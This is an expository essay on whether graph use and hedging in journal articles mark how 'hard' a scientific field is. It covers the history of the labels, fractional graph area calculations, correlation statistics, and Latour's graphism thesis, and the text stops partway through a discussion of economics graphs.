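# Graph use and hedging language as markers of how hard a field is

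## What field hardness means and what a textual marker must show

Academics and journalists often call some fields "hard" and others "soft". Physics and chemistry are at the hard end, sociology and political science are at the soft end, and biology, economics and psychology are somewhere between. Since the 1960s, researchers have looked for features of publications that follow the same order. A textual marker is a feature that a person or a program can count on the page and treat as a sign of what the field is like. One marker is the share of page area that graphs take up in journals. Another is the rate at which writers use hedges (words such as "might" that show less than full commitment to a claim) and boosters (words such as "clearly" that express certainty).

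Differences in these counts are harder to interpret than to measure. Physicists may print many graphs because they agree on so much that a curve can replace an argument, or because they collect numbers that plot well. Sociologists may hedge because their colleagues dispute their premises, or because they learned the habit from their teachers. Separating these possibilities requires some care with terms, since many writers treat a field's hardness and the agreement within it as the same thing.

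### Hardness is a rating

The idea of ordering the sciences is older than the labels. Fanelli (2010), in *"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, traces it to the French philosopher Auguste Comte (1798–1857), who put astronomy first, then physics and chemistry, then biology, then sociology. Comte ordered them by how general and complex their subjects are and how precisely people know those subjects. He put sociology last as the least developed science, though he also thought it the queen of the sciences.

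Shapin (2022), in *Hard science, soft science*, traces the labels "hard" and "soft" to the United States around the end of the Second World War. The earliest modern use Shapin found is a 1945 comment by the engineer Gano Dunn, who called the mathematical, physical and biological sciences hard because they predict results exactly, and called anthropology, psychology, sociology, economics and history soft because they do not. The labels then spread through arguments about research funding. In 1938 the social sciences had received almost a quarter of federal research funds. When Congress debated a National Science Foundation after the war, leading physicists and conservative politicians opposed giving the social sciences a share. Over the following decades of budget disputes, being called soft became a handicap for any field that applied for funding.

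People who called fields "hard" or "soft" seldom settled on what the labels meant. Shapin lists many candidate criteria, including prediction, quantification, controlled experiment, reproducibility, speed of progress and consensus, and finds little coherence in how people applied them. Fanelli (2019), in *A Theory and Methodology to Quantify Knowledge*, also acknowledges that softness has no precise definition, although the usual ordering of fields matches intuition.

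Researchers usually measure hardness by asking academics to rate or rank fields. In the best-known survey, from 1972, the sociologists Janice Lodahl and Gerald Gordon questioned faculty and department chairs in physics, chemistry, sociology and political science. *Barriers to the Advance of Organizational Science* (Pfeffer, 1993) reports that respondents ranked those four fields along with biology, economics and psychology, and that their rankings agreed well. *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text* (Evans, Gomez and McFarland, 2016) compares that survey with a study from 2000 and calls the rankings "remarkably consistent across time and raters". Both physicists and sociologists put physics and chemistry at the top, and sociologists put their own field near the bottom.

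That consistency makes hardness a stable perception but leaves open what the raters are responding to. The Psychologist, a British magazine, reported an experiment in which Douglas Krull and David Silvera asked 73 American college students how scientific various topics and pieces of equipment were. The students gave higher ratings to things from the natural sciences, and rated a microscope as more scientific than a questionnaire without seeing either put to use. Academics may judge differently, but if they judge even partly in this way, any marker tied to instruments and numbers will match their ratings, regardless of what researchers in the field agree on. This is a particular problem for graphs. Shapin recounts that the sociologist Norman Storer, who in 1966 gave the labels perhaps their first scholarly treatment, counted tables, graphs and equations as evidence of hardness. A later finding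 that hard fields use more graphs therefore partly reflects how hardness was defined early on.

### Consensus is agreement among researchers

Consensus is how far researchers in a field agree on its theories, methods and results. Unlike hardness, it does not depend on what outsiders think of the field, and in principle every survey respondent could be wrong about it. Lodahl and Gordon blurred the two by asking respondents to rank fields by the amount of consensus over law, theory and methodology. Their hardness ranking is therefore a ranking of supposed consensus. Pfeffer likewise warns that such surveys may capture perceived rather than actual agreement. Another part of Lodahl and Gordon's survey comes closer to measuring actual consensus. In it, social scientists reported less agreement than physical scientists did over course content and degree requirements.

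Agreement is easiest to find in teaching, though. In 1983 the sociologist Stephen Cole distinguished a field's core, the knowledge in undergraduate textbooks, from its research frontier, where researchers make new claims. Cole compared peer evaluations, citations and other evidence from the frontier and, as Evans and colleagues report, found few differences between fields at opposite ends of the hardness scale. But Fanelli and Glänzel (2013), in *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences*, point to a later quantitative review that combined Cole's evidence with other results and found a hierarchy. They attribute the contradiction to studies that compared one or two natural sciences with one or two social ones. The question matters for textual markers because journal articles come from the frontier. An article can rely on an agreed core while reporting something that many readers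 will dispute, and a count of its words or graphs does not separate the two.

A third term, paradigmaticness, is the degree to which a field works within one shared framework, or paradigm. The term comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who used "paradigm" in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) for an achievement, such as Newton's *Opticks*, that draws a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches and leaves them plenty of problems to solve. People who learn a field from the same models rarely disagree about its fundamentals. Optics had no shared paradigm before Newton. Some schools held that light was particles coming off bodies, some that it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and others that the medium interacted with something the eye sent out.

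Scientists can share a paradigm and still disagree about parts of it. In the eighteenth century, most people who studied electricity accepted Benjamin Franklin's theory. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed a version with two electrical fluids instead of one, and electricians stayed divided over it for many years. They concluded that no experiment could distinguish between the versions and carried on with work that both sides accepted. Scientists who share a paradigm can also agree on wrong answers. Shapin recounts that Kuhn arrived at the idea of a paradigm after a year among behavioural scientists at Stanford, who openly disagreed about which problems and methods were legitimate. Natural scientists did not disagree in that way, but Kuhn doubted that their answers were firmer or more permanent.

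For Kuhn, agreement comes first and fast progress follows, because researchers who take the foundations for granted can build on one another's work. The sociologist Randall Collins argued in 1994 that agreement and fast progress each promote the other. As Evans and colleagues describe his view, research technology let natural scientists discover new phenomena, discovery came to earn more credit than contesting old results, and agreement grew as people lost interest in the old disputes. If Collins is right, instruments help produce both the agreement and the data, so a textual feature that only reflects the use of instruments will also correlate with consensus, even though it doesn't result from consensus.

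### Why agreement should leave traces in a text

The argument that a field's level of agreement shows in its writing also begins with Kuhn. Each early writer on optics had to build the subject from its foundations, and directed much of the book at members of other schools. Once a paradigm is in place, textbook writers can explain the foundations and everyone else can start where the textbook stops. Franklin's success, in Kuhn's phrase, ended the "constant reiteration of fundamentals".

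An author must explain or defend whatever readers don't already take for granted. Readers who share a theory, a set of methods and a vocabulary take a great deal for granted, so texts written for them need fewer definitions, less defence of the method and less background. Counting these gives an indirect estimate of how much the readers had in common. Dissertation length is the standard example. Evans and colleagues report that the average length of a field's dissertations and their abstracts puts fields in close to the usual order, with shorter ones in harder fields. According to Pfeffer, a scale built from such lengths and from the longest chain of prerequisite courses in a department correlated above 0.8 with Lodahl and Gordon's survey.

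Fanelli and Glänzel applied the argument to many more features. They reasoned that where consensus is higher, papers should be shorter, cite fewer references and fewer books, and have titles with more words relative to the paper's length. They also expected fewer first-person pronouns, since researchers have less reason to refer to themselves when a claim holds for everyone. In nearly 29,000 papers from 12 disciplines, most of these features put the biological sciences between the physical and the social sciences, which fits the argument. The same reasoning roughly applies to graphs and hedges. Writers can explain a curve in less text when readers already know what the axes mean, and can soften a claim less when readers accept the method behind it.

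Anyone who uses a marker has to reverse this argument and infer agreement from omission. This is a problem because authors also leave things out for other reasons, and genre is a large one. A genre is a kind of text with its own purpose, readers and conventions, such as a journal article, an abstract, a monograph or a forum post. In Kuhn's history, genre changed at the same time as agreement. Before the paradigm, students of electricity wrote books for anyone who might be interested; afterwards they wrote brief articles for colleagues. The articles may be brief because the colleagues agreed, or because articles for specialists are brief whether or not the specialists agree. Kuhn's example cannot separate these explanations, and neither can a comparison between a field that publishes mostly articles and one that still publishes books.

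### Four tests for a marker

Four questions help to decide whether a marker is a sign of agreement, and some favourable answers are much stronger evidence than others.

*Does it order fields correctly?* A marker of hardness that fails this test is of no use, but the test is easy to pass. If the three natural sciences hold the top three places among the seven fields in Lodahl and Gordon's survey, a marker that separated them from the four social sciences but ordered the fields within each group at random would still have an average rank correlation of 0.75 with the survey. The figure of 0.8 for dissertations and course chains is less impressive by comparison. Fanelli and Glänzel designed their study around this problem. They treated the biological sciences as the deciding case, because a simple split between natural and social science gives no reason to expect biology in the middle. They also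 separated the molecular fields of biology from botany, zoology and ecology.

One test of a marker is whether it ranks subfields within a discipline by hardness. Psychologists who study perception and psychologists who study counselling hold the same degree and often follow the same style manual. If a marker still ranks their subfields by hardness, the conventions of the discipline as a whole cannot be the reason. *Varieties of (Scientific) Creativity* argues that the hierarchy continues inside disciplines, so there should be differences for a marker to detect. Fanelli and Glänzel also expect some high-consensus fields within the social sciences and some soft ones within physics and biology, and a good marker should identify these despite the reputation of the parent discipline. However, subfields can still differ in the data they collect, and this comparison does not control for that.

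A marker should change when agreement in a field changes, and only then. Comparing fields at a single date cannot test this. The test needs a case with a known history, such as electrical research between 1740 and 1780, or one of the modern debates in which, as Evans and colleagues note, Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman used citation networks to trace agreement as it formed. A marker counted in papers from such a debate should shift at about the time the citations do. Evans and colleagues also observe that online publishing has loosened the limits on article length and made the ratio of figures to page area harder to measure, and they give this as a reason to measure agreement from vocabulary instead. Because of these changes, a marker based on length or area could drift for years in a field where agreement stayed the same.

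Hardness must explain a marker's pattern better than rival explanations do. In 1970 the physicist and historian Derek de Solla Price proposed an earlier marker of hardness, the share of a paper's references that are less than about five years old. It ordered fields well. Shapin gives values of 60 to 70 per cent for physics and biochemistry, 40 to 45 for American sociology journals and 8 for the history of science journal *Isis*. But the faster a field grows, the larger the share of its literature that is recent. If a field grows by ten per cent a year, about 39 per cent of everything published in it appeared in the last five years, so authors who chose their references at random would score about 39. At five per cent growth they would score about 22. Later work, which Evans and colleagues review, attributed Price's pattern to such growth rates, and in Fanelli and Glänzel's combined analysis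 the index was among the weakest predictors.

Journal rejection rates were a better marker. Physical and biological journals typically accepted 60 per cent or more of submissions, while journals in sociology, psychology and political science accepted 20 per cent or less. Pfeffer reports that Lowell Hargens followed 30 journals over time and found that large changes in the number of submissions barely changed the rejection rate. This is evidence against a shortage of pages as the explanation, though it does not by itself establish that consensus is the cause.

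The main rival explanations for differences in graph use and hedging are the type of data a field collects, the genre it publishes in, the house style of its journals and what its students learn about writing. *We may conclude that*, a study of the conclusions of research articles in Chinese and English, found more words expressing the writer's stance in soft fields than in hard ones. It suggests disciplinary norms, more literary training and longer articles as reasons, none of which concerns agreement within a field. Counting these words per 1,000 words of text corrects for the simplest effect of article length, but not for norms or training.

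Fanelli and Glänzel answer a general form of this objection, which is that sociologists just learn to write long papers and cite old books. They accept that culture shapes such habits but think the subject matter constrains the culture. They argue that if the habits were arbitrary, most fields would by now have copied the style of astrophysics papers because of the field's prestige. They add that some of their measures, such as how often papers share references, are collective patterns that no single author controls. The second reply is stronger, but it does not apply to graphs or hedges, which an author or editor can add or remove at will. The closest measure to hedging in their data is the use of first-person pronouns, which they had identified beforehand as the feature most likely to reflect tradition or journal style. Of their measures, pronoun use gave the most support to a simple division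 between natural and social science.

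## The share of page area given to graphs

Researchers usually measure graph use as fractional graph area (FGA), the share of total page area that graphs take up in a sample of articles. In *Scientific Graphs and the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, Smith, Best and colleagues (2000) found that FGA followed hardness almost exactly across seven fields. They took their graph measurements from *Graphs in Scientific Publications* (1984), the statistician William Cleveland's survey of how scientists use graphs.

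### How to calculate it

For a single article, the formula is

FGA = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) ÷ (P × A)

where g₁ to gₙ are the areas of the article's n graphs, P is its number of pages and A is the area of one page.

Suppose an article has ten pages, each 20 by 25 centimetres, for a total page area of 5,000 square centimetres. It contains four graphs. Two measure 9 by 8 centimetres, one measures 9 by 10, and one runs across both columns at 18 by 10. Together they cover 72 + 72 + 90 + 180 = 414 square centimetres, so the article's FGA is 414 ÷ 5,000, or 8.3 per cent.

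The result depends on whether the measurer counts the margins. Without them, if the printed block on each page is 18 by 22 centimetres, the total area falls to 3,960 square centimetres and the same article scores 10.5 per cent. Either rule works for comparing fields if the measurer keeps to it, but scores from studies with different rules are not comparable.

A field's graph share depends on how its articles are combined. If a sample contains a ten-page article with graphs on 8.28 per cent of its page area and a forty-page article with no graphs, both with the same page size, dividing total graph area by total page area gives 1.7 per cent. Averaging the two articles' percentages gives 4.1 per cent. The first method gives long articles more weight, which matters if some fields publish much longer articles than others.

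The formula can also be written as a product:

FGA = (n ÷ P) × (average graph area ÷ A)

FGA is the number of graphs per page multiplied by the share of a page that an average graph fills. The ten-page article has 0.4 graphs per page, and its average graph fills 20.7 per cent of a page, which again gives an FGA of 8.3 per cent. One journal can therefore have a higher FGA than another because it prints more graphs per page or larger ones.

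*An initial survey of fractional graph and table area in behavioral journals* (Kubina, Kostewicz and Datchuk, 2008) describes fractional graph area (FGA) as the proportion of page space that displays statistical graphics. Line charts, bar charts, scatter plots and histograms count because the position or length of their marks stands for a quantity. Photographs, drawings of apparatus, flow charts and equations do not count. Tables are also excluded, even when their numbers could have been plotted, and have their own measure, fractional table area.

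Some images are hard to classify. Molecular biologists often print scans of gels, in which the position of a band indicates the size of a molecule. Ariga and Tashiro (2022), in *Change in the graphics of journal articles in the life sciences field*, classified the graphics in the biology journal *Cell* and put such scans in a separate category from charts, though they noted that the scans have coordinates, as graphs do. Their chart category also includes heat maps, network diagrams and three-dimensional computer graphics, some of which would not count as statistical graphs under a stricter definition. In a field that prints many such images, the definition of a graph could change the FGA considerably.

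### Cleveland's survey of 57 journals

Cleveland measured graphs in 57 journals by hand. Biancani writes in *A Hard Science is Good to Find* that, for the 30 journals Smith and colleagues later used, the sample was 50 randomly chosen articles per journal, and quotes Cleveland calling the work "detailed and intensive".

The journals devoted between 0 and 31 per cent of their page area to graphs. At 31 per cent, a ten-page article would contain about fifteen graphs if the average graph filled a fifth of a page. Natural science journals used far more graphs than journals in mathematics or the social sciences. Social science journals often reported large amounts of observational data without any graphs, so a lack of data to plot does not always explain the difference.

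Most of the variation between journals came from the number of graphs, and little came from their size. It is therefore unlikely that natural science journals gave more space to graphs just because their layouts print each one larger. Counting graphs per page would also have put the journals in much the same order as measuring area did, with far less work.

Cleveland's survey compared groups of journals by subject. It did not measure hardness, so comparing graph use with hardness requires a separate hardness value for each field.

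### The correlation with hardness

Smith and colleagues tested a claim by the French sociologist Bruno Latour that graphs are essential to science because they put phenomena into a compact and persuasive form. They compared the average share of page area given to graphs in seven disciplines with scientists' perceptions of how hard each discipline is. From hardest to softest, the disciplines were physics, chemistry, biology, medicine, psychology, economics and sociology. The correlation was 0.97, where 1 would mean that the seven disciplines lay exactly on a rising straight line when plotted. They also found a correlation of 0.93 across ten specialties within psychology.

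The second result is in some ways more informative, because a difference in house style between psychology and physics cannot produce a pattern within psychology. The pattern could still come from differences in data, since a psychologist who records reaction times has more to plot than one who writes up counselling sessions.

Cleveland had finished measuring long before anyone compared the results with hardness ratings, so a wish to confirm the hierarchy could not have influenced what Cleveland counted as a graph. But Smith and colleagues used only 30 of Cleveland's 57 journals, an average of about four per discipline, and a discipline's score depends on which journals represent it. In psychology, for example, Kubina and colleagues found that 11 journals of behaviour analysis together scored in the range of the social sciences, while the most established of them scored in the range of the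 natural sciences.

Later surveys have added values for softer fields. *Graphs, Tables, and Scientific Illustrations* (Caissie, Goggin and Best, 2017) covers 357 articles published between 1995 and 2009 in 24 journals of gerontology, the study of ageing. Graphs took up 2.32 per cent of the page space. For comparison, the paper gives 6.6 per cent for psychology and 1.7 per cent for criminology and criminal justice. If each graph fills a fifth of a page, a ten-page article would have about three graphs in psychology, one in gerontology and slightly less than one in criminology. The difference between gerontology and criminology is about one graph in every three articles, too little to support a claim that one field is harder than the other.

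The correlation of 0.97 is between FGA and ratings that Biancani describes as scientists' perceptions of how developed each field's paradigm is. It therefore shows that graph use matches a field's reputation. It doesn't show that graph use matches agreement among the field's researchers, though Evans and colleagues list FGA as one of the two most successful measures of consensus.

### How much seven fields can show

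Although the scores for the seven disciplines come from about 1,500 articles, each discipline enters the correlation only once, as an average. The margin of error therefore depends on there being seven points. The usual way to estimate it is a method devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher, which converts the correlation r into a quantity z whose sampling error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)], with a standard error of 1 ÷ √(n − 3)

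For r = 0.97, z is 2.09. With seven points the standard error is 1 ÷ √4, or 0.5, so the 95 per cent interval for z is 2.09 ± 1.96 × 0.5, or 1.11 to 3.07. This corresponds to correlations from 0.80 to 0.996. For the ten psychology specialties, z is 1.66 and the standard error is 0.38, so the interval for r runs from 0.72 to 0.98.

Both intervals are well above zero, so chance alone is a poor explanation for either result. It is less clear how well FGA orders fields within the natural sciences or within the social sciences. A marker that separated the first four disciplines from the last three but ordered each group at random would average a rank correlation of 0.75, a little below the lower limit of 0.80. Of the 144 orderings it could produce (24 for the first group times 6 for the second), only 6, about 4 per cent, have a rank correlation of 0.96 or higher. The comparison with the reported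 0.97 is rough, because that figure may be based on ratings rather than ranks. It still suggests that FGA probably does more than separate the two groups, but the evidence for this is much weaker than Smith and colleagues' phrase "almost perfectly" implies.

A rank correlation can also be high when every field is out of place. Suppose the ten specialties start in the correct order, and then the first changes places with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on through the list. The rank correlation is still 0.94. A value of 0.93 is therefore good evidence of a general trend from hard to soft, but it doesn't reliably show which of two neighbouring specialties is harder.

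Fisher's method also assumes that the fields are a random sample of the fields they represent, which these seven are not. They range from physics to sociology, covering most of the hardness scale, and a wider spread raises the correlation even when the scatter around the line stays the same. Seven fields from the middle of the scale would probably give a lower correlation. The sample also leaves out mathematics, whose journals print few graphs.

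### Field averages and single papers

Smith and colleagues treated hardness as a property of a field, so every physics paper has the same value. The correlation between hardness and graph use therefore cannot explain why one physics paper has ten graphs and another has none. It also makes graphs look like a better guide to a paper's field than they are, because it is calculated from field averages, which hide the differences between papers.

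The size of this effect depends on how much papers vary within a field. Let B be the variance between field averages and W the variance between papers in the same field. If each field contributes the same number of papers, the correlation between a paper's FGA and the hardness of its field is

r for papers = r for field averages × √[B ÷ (B + W)]

For example, if field averages have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and papers within a field have a standard deviation of 10, then B is 25, W is 100, and the correlation falls from 0.97 for field averages to 0.43 for individual papers. Squaring these correlations shows that hardness accounts for 94 per cent of the variation between field averages but only 19 per cent of the variation between papers.

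Those standard deviations are invented, but data on figure counts suggest that real papers vary at least as much. *SciGA* (2025) describes a dataset of about 145,000 papers from the preprint server arXiv, with an average of 6.16 figures per paper and a spread of 5.86. Astrophysics papers often have more than 10 figures, while mathematics papers have about 4. These counts include diagrams and photographs, so they are only a rough substitute for counts of graphs. If every field's average lies between 4 and 10 figures, the standard deviation of those averages is at most 3, half the range. If the reported spread is also a standard deviation, differences between fields account for at most 3² ÷ 5.86², or 26 per cent, of the variance between papers. The correlation between a paper's number of figures and any property of its field, including hardness, could then be at most about 0.51.

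A single paper is even less informative in fields where graphs are scarce. In a ten-page article, one graph that fills a fifth of a page adds 2 percentage points to the FGA, more than three times the gap between gerontology and criminology. If its author decided to graph the data in a table, the article's score could move from well below the criminology average to nearly the gerontology average.

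Large samples reduce this noise. If graph share varies within a field with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the standard error of the average is about 1.4 points for 50 papers and 0.7 for 200. With 200 papers from each field, the gap between psychology and gerontology would be clear, but the gap between gerontology and criminology would not. This calculation treats the papers as independent, but papers from the same journal share editors and a format, so the true errors are probably larger. Adding a new journal usually helps more than adding papers from a journal already sampled.

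### Measuring articles online

FGA was easiest to define when every article appeared on paper. Online articles often link to their figures instead of showing them beside the text, so Evans and colleagues suggest that FGA may become obsolete. On a web page, the same graph can appear as a thumbnail or fill the screen, and the article has no fixed number of pages to use as the formula's denominator.

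Most online journals also publish each article as a PDF with fixed pages, so page area can usually still be measured. Supplementary files cause more trouble. Among the *Cell* articles that Ariga and Tashiro sampled from 2014, the main text contained 1,191 graphics and the online supplements contained another 979. Measuring only the main pages would have missed 45 per cent of the graphics. An author could also lower an article's FGA by moving graphs to the supplement, without changing the research. Including supplements is a problem too, because they can be any length and few people may read them.

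Software can at least remove the labour that limited Cleveland to 57 journals. Lee, West and Howe (2016), in *Viziometrics*, classified 4.8 million figures from more than 650,000 papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. They first labelled 3,271 images by hand as plots, photographs, diagrams, tables or equations. Their program cut each image into small patches, sorted the patches into 200 common types, and predicted the label from how often each type appeared in each quarter of the image. Counting the quarters separately helps identify graphs, because axes usually lie along the left and bottom edges. The program classified 91.5 per cent of the images correctly.

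The harder step was splitting figures with several panels. About 30 per cent of the images contained more than one chart, photograph or diagram. The program found about 475,000 plots before splitting and 3.6 million afterwards. A program that treats each numbered figure as one item would therefore miss most of the graphs in this literature.

Splitting also introduces errors. The program recognised 86.3 per cent of multi-panel figures, extracted 82.9 per cent of their panels correctly in a test on 500 such figures, and recognised 90.2 per cent of plots. If these errors are independent, it correctly handles only about 64 per cent of the plots inside multi-panel figures. An error rate that was the same in every field would have little effect on comparisons between fields. But a field whose papers have twelve panels per figure would lose more graphs than one whose papers print each graph separately,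 and could appear softer for that reason alone. Lee and colleagues trained and tested the program on biomedical images, so its accuracy on physics or sociology papers is also uncertain.

Two researchers could run reliable software on the same papers and still report quite different numbers if they had different rules for what counts as one graph. Ariga and Tashiro counted a graphic as one item if it made sense alone and a single line could be drawn around it. They treated panels that share an axis as one graphic, and likewise a row of stills from one film. Under these rules, the 137 figures in the main text of the 2014 articles contained nearly nine graphics each. In the *SciGA* dataset, counting subfigures raises the average per paper from 6.16 to 7.92.

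Lee and colleagues divided the number of figures of each type by the number of pages instead of measuring area. Cleveland's finding that the number of graphs mattered more than their size gives this shortcut some support, but it describes journals from before 1984. A count now gives the same weight to a full-width graph and a small panel in a crowded figure. For PDFs, a better option is software that draws a box around each graph and adds up the areas, so the original formula can be used again. Online articles without fixed pages need a different denominator, such as the number of words. Scores per 1,000 words would allow comparisons between online texts, but comparing them with Cleveland's percentages would require measuring some of the same articles both ways.

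## Why graph use might track hardness, and where the link breaks

Smith and colleagues explained the match between graph use and hardness using Latour's claim that graphs are essential to science, which researchers call the graphism thesis. Latour wanted to account for the success of science without supposing that scientists have better minds than other people. In *Visualisation and Cognition* (1986), he dismissed the idea that a "new man" appeared in the sixteenth century and found a more economical explanation in what scientists do with marks on paper.

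### How a trace wins an argument

Latour (1987), in *Science in Action*, imagines a reader who doubts a published claim about endorphin, a substance that seems to act like morphine. The reader visits the laboratory, where the claim's author has fixed a strip of guinea pig gut between two electrodes in a glass chamber. The gut contracts regularly, and each contraction sends out an electric pulse that moves a pen over graph paper. The line drops when the author injects endorphin and recovers when he adds naloxone, a drug that counteracts morphine. The reader can see these changes only on the graph paper.

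Latour calls such a trace an inscription, and he defines an instrument as any set-up, whatever its cost or sophistication, that provides a visual display for a scientific text. A statistical office with hundreds of staff is an instrument if its work produces a published graph of monthly inflation. So is a primatologist with binoculars and a pencil, if her notes on baboons are turned into a graph. A thermometer is not an instrument if its readings are only a step towards the display that readers see.

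Once the effect is on paper, researchers can do things with it that they could not do with the gut. They can print it in a journal, send it abroad, and compare it with the trace for morphine. They can also measure the drop at several doses and plot it against the dose. If a known and an unknown chemical produce the same slope, they have some reason to think the two are alike. Latour calls such records "immutable mobiles" because they travel without changing.

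Anyone who still disagrees has to contest everything behind the trace: the pen, the electronics, the gut and the purity of the endorphin. That takes guinea pigs, surgical equipment, technicians and skill, whereas disputing an ordinary opinion takes only another opinion. Because "arguing is costly", in Latour's words, most doubters give up.

The effort needed to dispute a claim protects false claims too. In the early 1900s the French physicist Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, and for a few years other people developed theories and medical uses for it. The American physicist Robert Wood did not believe the papers and visited Blondlot's laboratory. In the dim room, Wood secretly removed the aluminium prism on which the effect supposedly depended, and Blondlot kept getting the same result. Physicists then came to regard the marks on Blondlot's plates as smudges rather than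 evidence of N-rays.

### From one graph to a whole field

The gut experiment concerns a single claim, while Smith and colleagues compared whole disciplines, so linking the two takes several more steps. Fields with more instruments produce more traces. Readers find traces persuasive and difficult to challenge, so disputes end sooner. Researchers in those fields therefore agree on more, and academics rate such fields as hard. Hard fields should therefore print more graphs. The correlation of 0.97 is between graph area and hardness ratings, and does not test the intermediate step, that graphs bring disputes to an end.

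Parts of Latour's own book suggest the opposite. He argues that scientific literature becomes more technical when controversies flare up, because authors bring in more evidence to fend off critics. One of his examples is the tank that Raymond Davis built in a South Dakota gold mine to detect particles from the sun called neutrinos. While nobody objects, astrophysicists can treat the apparatus as one instrument with one result. In a fierce dispute, they divide it into several instruments, each with a display that critics judge separately. Settled facts need no display, so a programmer who writes software for comparing DNA sequences takes the double helix for granted and has no reason to print the X-ray pictures that Watson and Crick struggled to obtain. If this is typical, a field could print many graphs because its members disagree.

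Some direct evidence on whether graphs make people agree comes from behaviour analysis, a branch of psychology whose researchers often judge an experiment by looking at a graph of each subject's behaviour. Kyonka, Mitchell and Bizo (2019), in *Beyond inference by eye*, cite studies from 1979 and 2016 in which agreement between people interpreting such graphs was often low. Agreement was generally higher among behaviour analysts with more training and recognised expertise. Graphs may therefore settle arguments mainly among people who have already learned to read them in the same way, in which case much of their agreement exists before they see the graph. In a related example from Latour, a visitor to a laboratory sees only a dip in a line until the author explains that it is endorphin.

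The sociologist Roger Krohn gave another account, with more emphasis on vision, in *Why Are Graphs So Central in Science?* (1991). As Ariga and Tashiro summarise it, graphs let researchers use visual perception and pattern recognition, while tables do not give them the whole picture. A reader can easily miss a bend in a column of forty numbers that would be obvious in a plot. On this account, graphs help scientists make discoveries as well as defend them. Perception alone cannot explain why fields differ in their use of graphs, since it does not differ between sociologists and physicists. Krohn treated it as one influence among others, including culture and social organisation. Those influences could vary between fields, but his account gives no reason to expect the order that Smith and colleagues found.

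### Tables, photographs and equations

Tables, photographs and equations are also inscriptions that keep their form when moved from place to place. If that were enough to produce agreement, hard fields should use more of each than soft fields do.

Storer expected harder fields to print more tables. *Science and its significant other* (2017) reports that his 1967 comparison of hard and soft sciences left out history partly because its journals printed so few. But in a 2002 article on psychology, Smith, Best and colleagues found that harder subfields printed more graphs but fewer tables. These subfields also made less use of inferential statistics, which are methods for judging whether a result in a sample could be due to chance. Smith, Best and colleagues concluded that having more numerical data does not by itself explain why harder subfields print more graphs, because it would lead them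 to print more tables as well.

This is a good argument against the amount of data as the explanation. In gerontology, a soft field by its graph area, tables and graphs together fill about 11 per cent of page space, and tables take up nearly four times as much space as graphs. But the argument does not address differences in the kind of data. A two-second recording of eye movements contains hundreds of readings and is almost useless as a table. Average questionnaire scores for four groups fit into a four-row table, and a graph of them adds little.

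The same article recommended that psychologists draw more graphs, partly as an alternative to significance tests. *Bolstering Science and Practice Through Graphism* (Smith, Best and Stubbs, 2003) replied to two published comments on the article. The recommendation makes sense if graphs help a field to progress. If they are only a by-product of the way hard fields work, a soft field that printed more of them would look harder without otherwise changing.

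Graphs and statistical tests do not have to compete for space in a paper. Kyonka and colleagues examined 240 articles published between 1992 and 2017 in the *Journal of the Experimental Analysis of Behavior*, which has a tradition of suspicion toward significance tests. Even so, 56 per cent of the articles reported one, and the share rose over the period. Articles with a test averaged 6.44 figures, and those without one averaged 6.13. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 0.7 fewer figures in articles with a test to 1.3 more, so tests did not noticeably displace figures in this journal. The opposite trends across psychology's subfields probably reflect different ways of doing research, and do not necessarily mean that individual authors choose between a graph and a test.

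*Visual Inscriptions in the Scientific Hierarchy* (Arsenault, Smith and Beauchamp, 2006) extended the comparison to other displays in the journals of seven disciplines. Illustrations other than graphs were also more common in harder disciplines, but tables and equations showed no systematic relation to hardness. Arsenault and colleagues suggested that how scientific a discipline seems may depend more on how visual it is than on how mathematical.

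The result for equations fits poorly with Latour's writing, which sometimes treats equations as the most mobile inscriptions of all. But seven disciplines are too few to rule out a relation between equations and hardness. By Fisher's method, an observed correlation of zero across seven points has a 95 per cent interval from −0.75 to 0.75. If the true correlation were 0.6, a survey of this size would fail to detect it about seven times in ten.

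"Visual" also covers displays with little in common. Arsenault and colleagues found photographs mostly in biomedical fields and conceptual diagrams mostly in soft ones. A critic who doubts a photograph of stained tissue may have to prepare another specimen and put it under a microscope, while a critic of a diagram in which arrows join boxes labelled "status" and "trust" can redraw the arrows in a minute. Latour's argument about how hard it is to dissent applies to the photograph and hardly at all to the diagram, so it fits these results better than the general claim that hard fields are more visual.

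Other evidence suggests that a field's choice of displays depends on its methods. Among biomedical fields, Lee and colleagues found relatively many photographs per page in cell biology and pathology, whose researchers study tissue under microscopes. Medicinal chemistry and computational biology had fewer photographs and more plots and diagrams. Internal medicine had relatively many tables. Ranking these fields by how much their members agree would be unlikely to produce the same pattern. Publishing formats also matter. Ariga (2026), in *New visual culture of science*, links the spread of graphical abstracts, which are pictorial summaries of papers, to the move to online journals.

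### Mathematics, economics and behaviour analysis

Mathematics is the clearest exception to the pattern. Its journals print few graphs, yet people usually count it among the hard fields, and mathematicians seldom argue for long about whether a proof is correct. *Delineating Knowledge Domains in the Scientific Literature Using Visual Information* (2019) grouped fields by the types of figures in their papers and found that mathematics, statistics, computer science and mathematical physics stood apart from the rest.

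Leaving mathematics out of the comparison makes a large difference to the correlation. Suppose that graph use ranks the original seven disciplines exactly by hardness, for a rank correlation of 1. Adding mathematics as the hardest of eight lowers the correlation to 0.33 if it uses the fewest graphs, or to 0.76 if it ranks immediately below physics, chemistry, biology and medicine in graph use.

One response is to restrict the claim to empirical fields, which is reasonable because mathematicians have no phenomenon for an instrument to record. A critic with years of training can check each step of a proof with little equipment. But restricting the claim means accepting that researchers can reach very high agreement without graphs, so a low FGA alone doesn't show that a field lacks agreement.

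Economics raises a different problem, because many of its best-known graphs contain no data. *Concrete abstractions*, an essay by the artists Ibghy and Lemmens, describes how the subject acquired them. In 1865 William Stanley Jevons plotted the price of coal against the quantity sold, with a dot for each of eight years. He then drew a smooth dashed curve where he thought the dots would have fallen if the observations had been more accurate. In 1890 Alfred Marshall put a supply curve and a demand curve on the same axes, so that they crossed at equilibrium. Ibghy and Lemmens consider the emphasis on graphs in economics unusual among the sciences.

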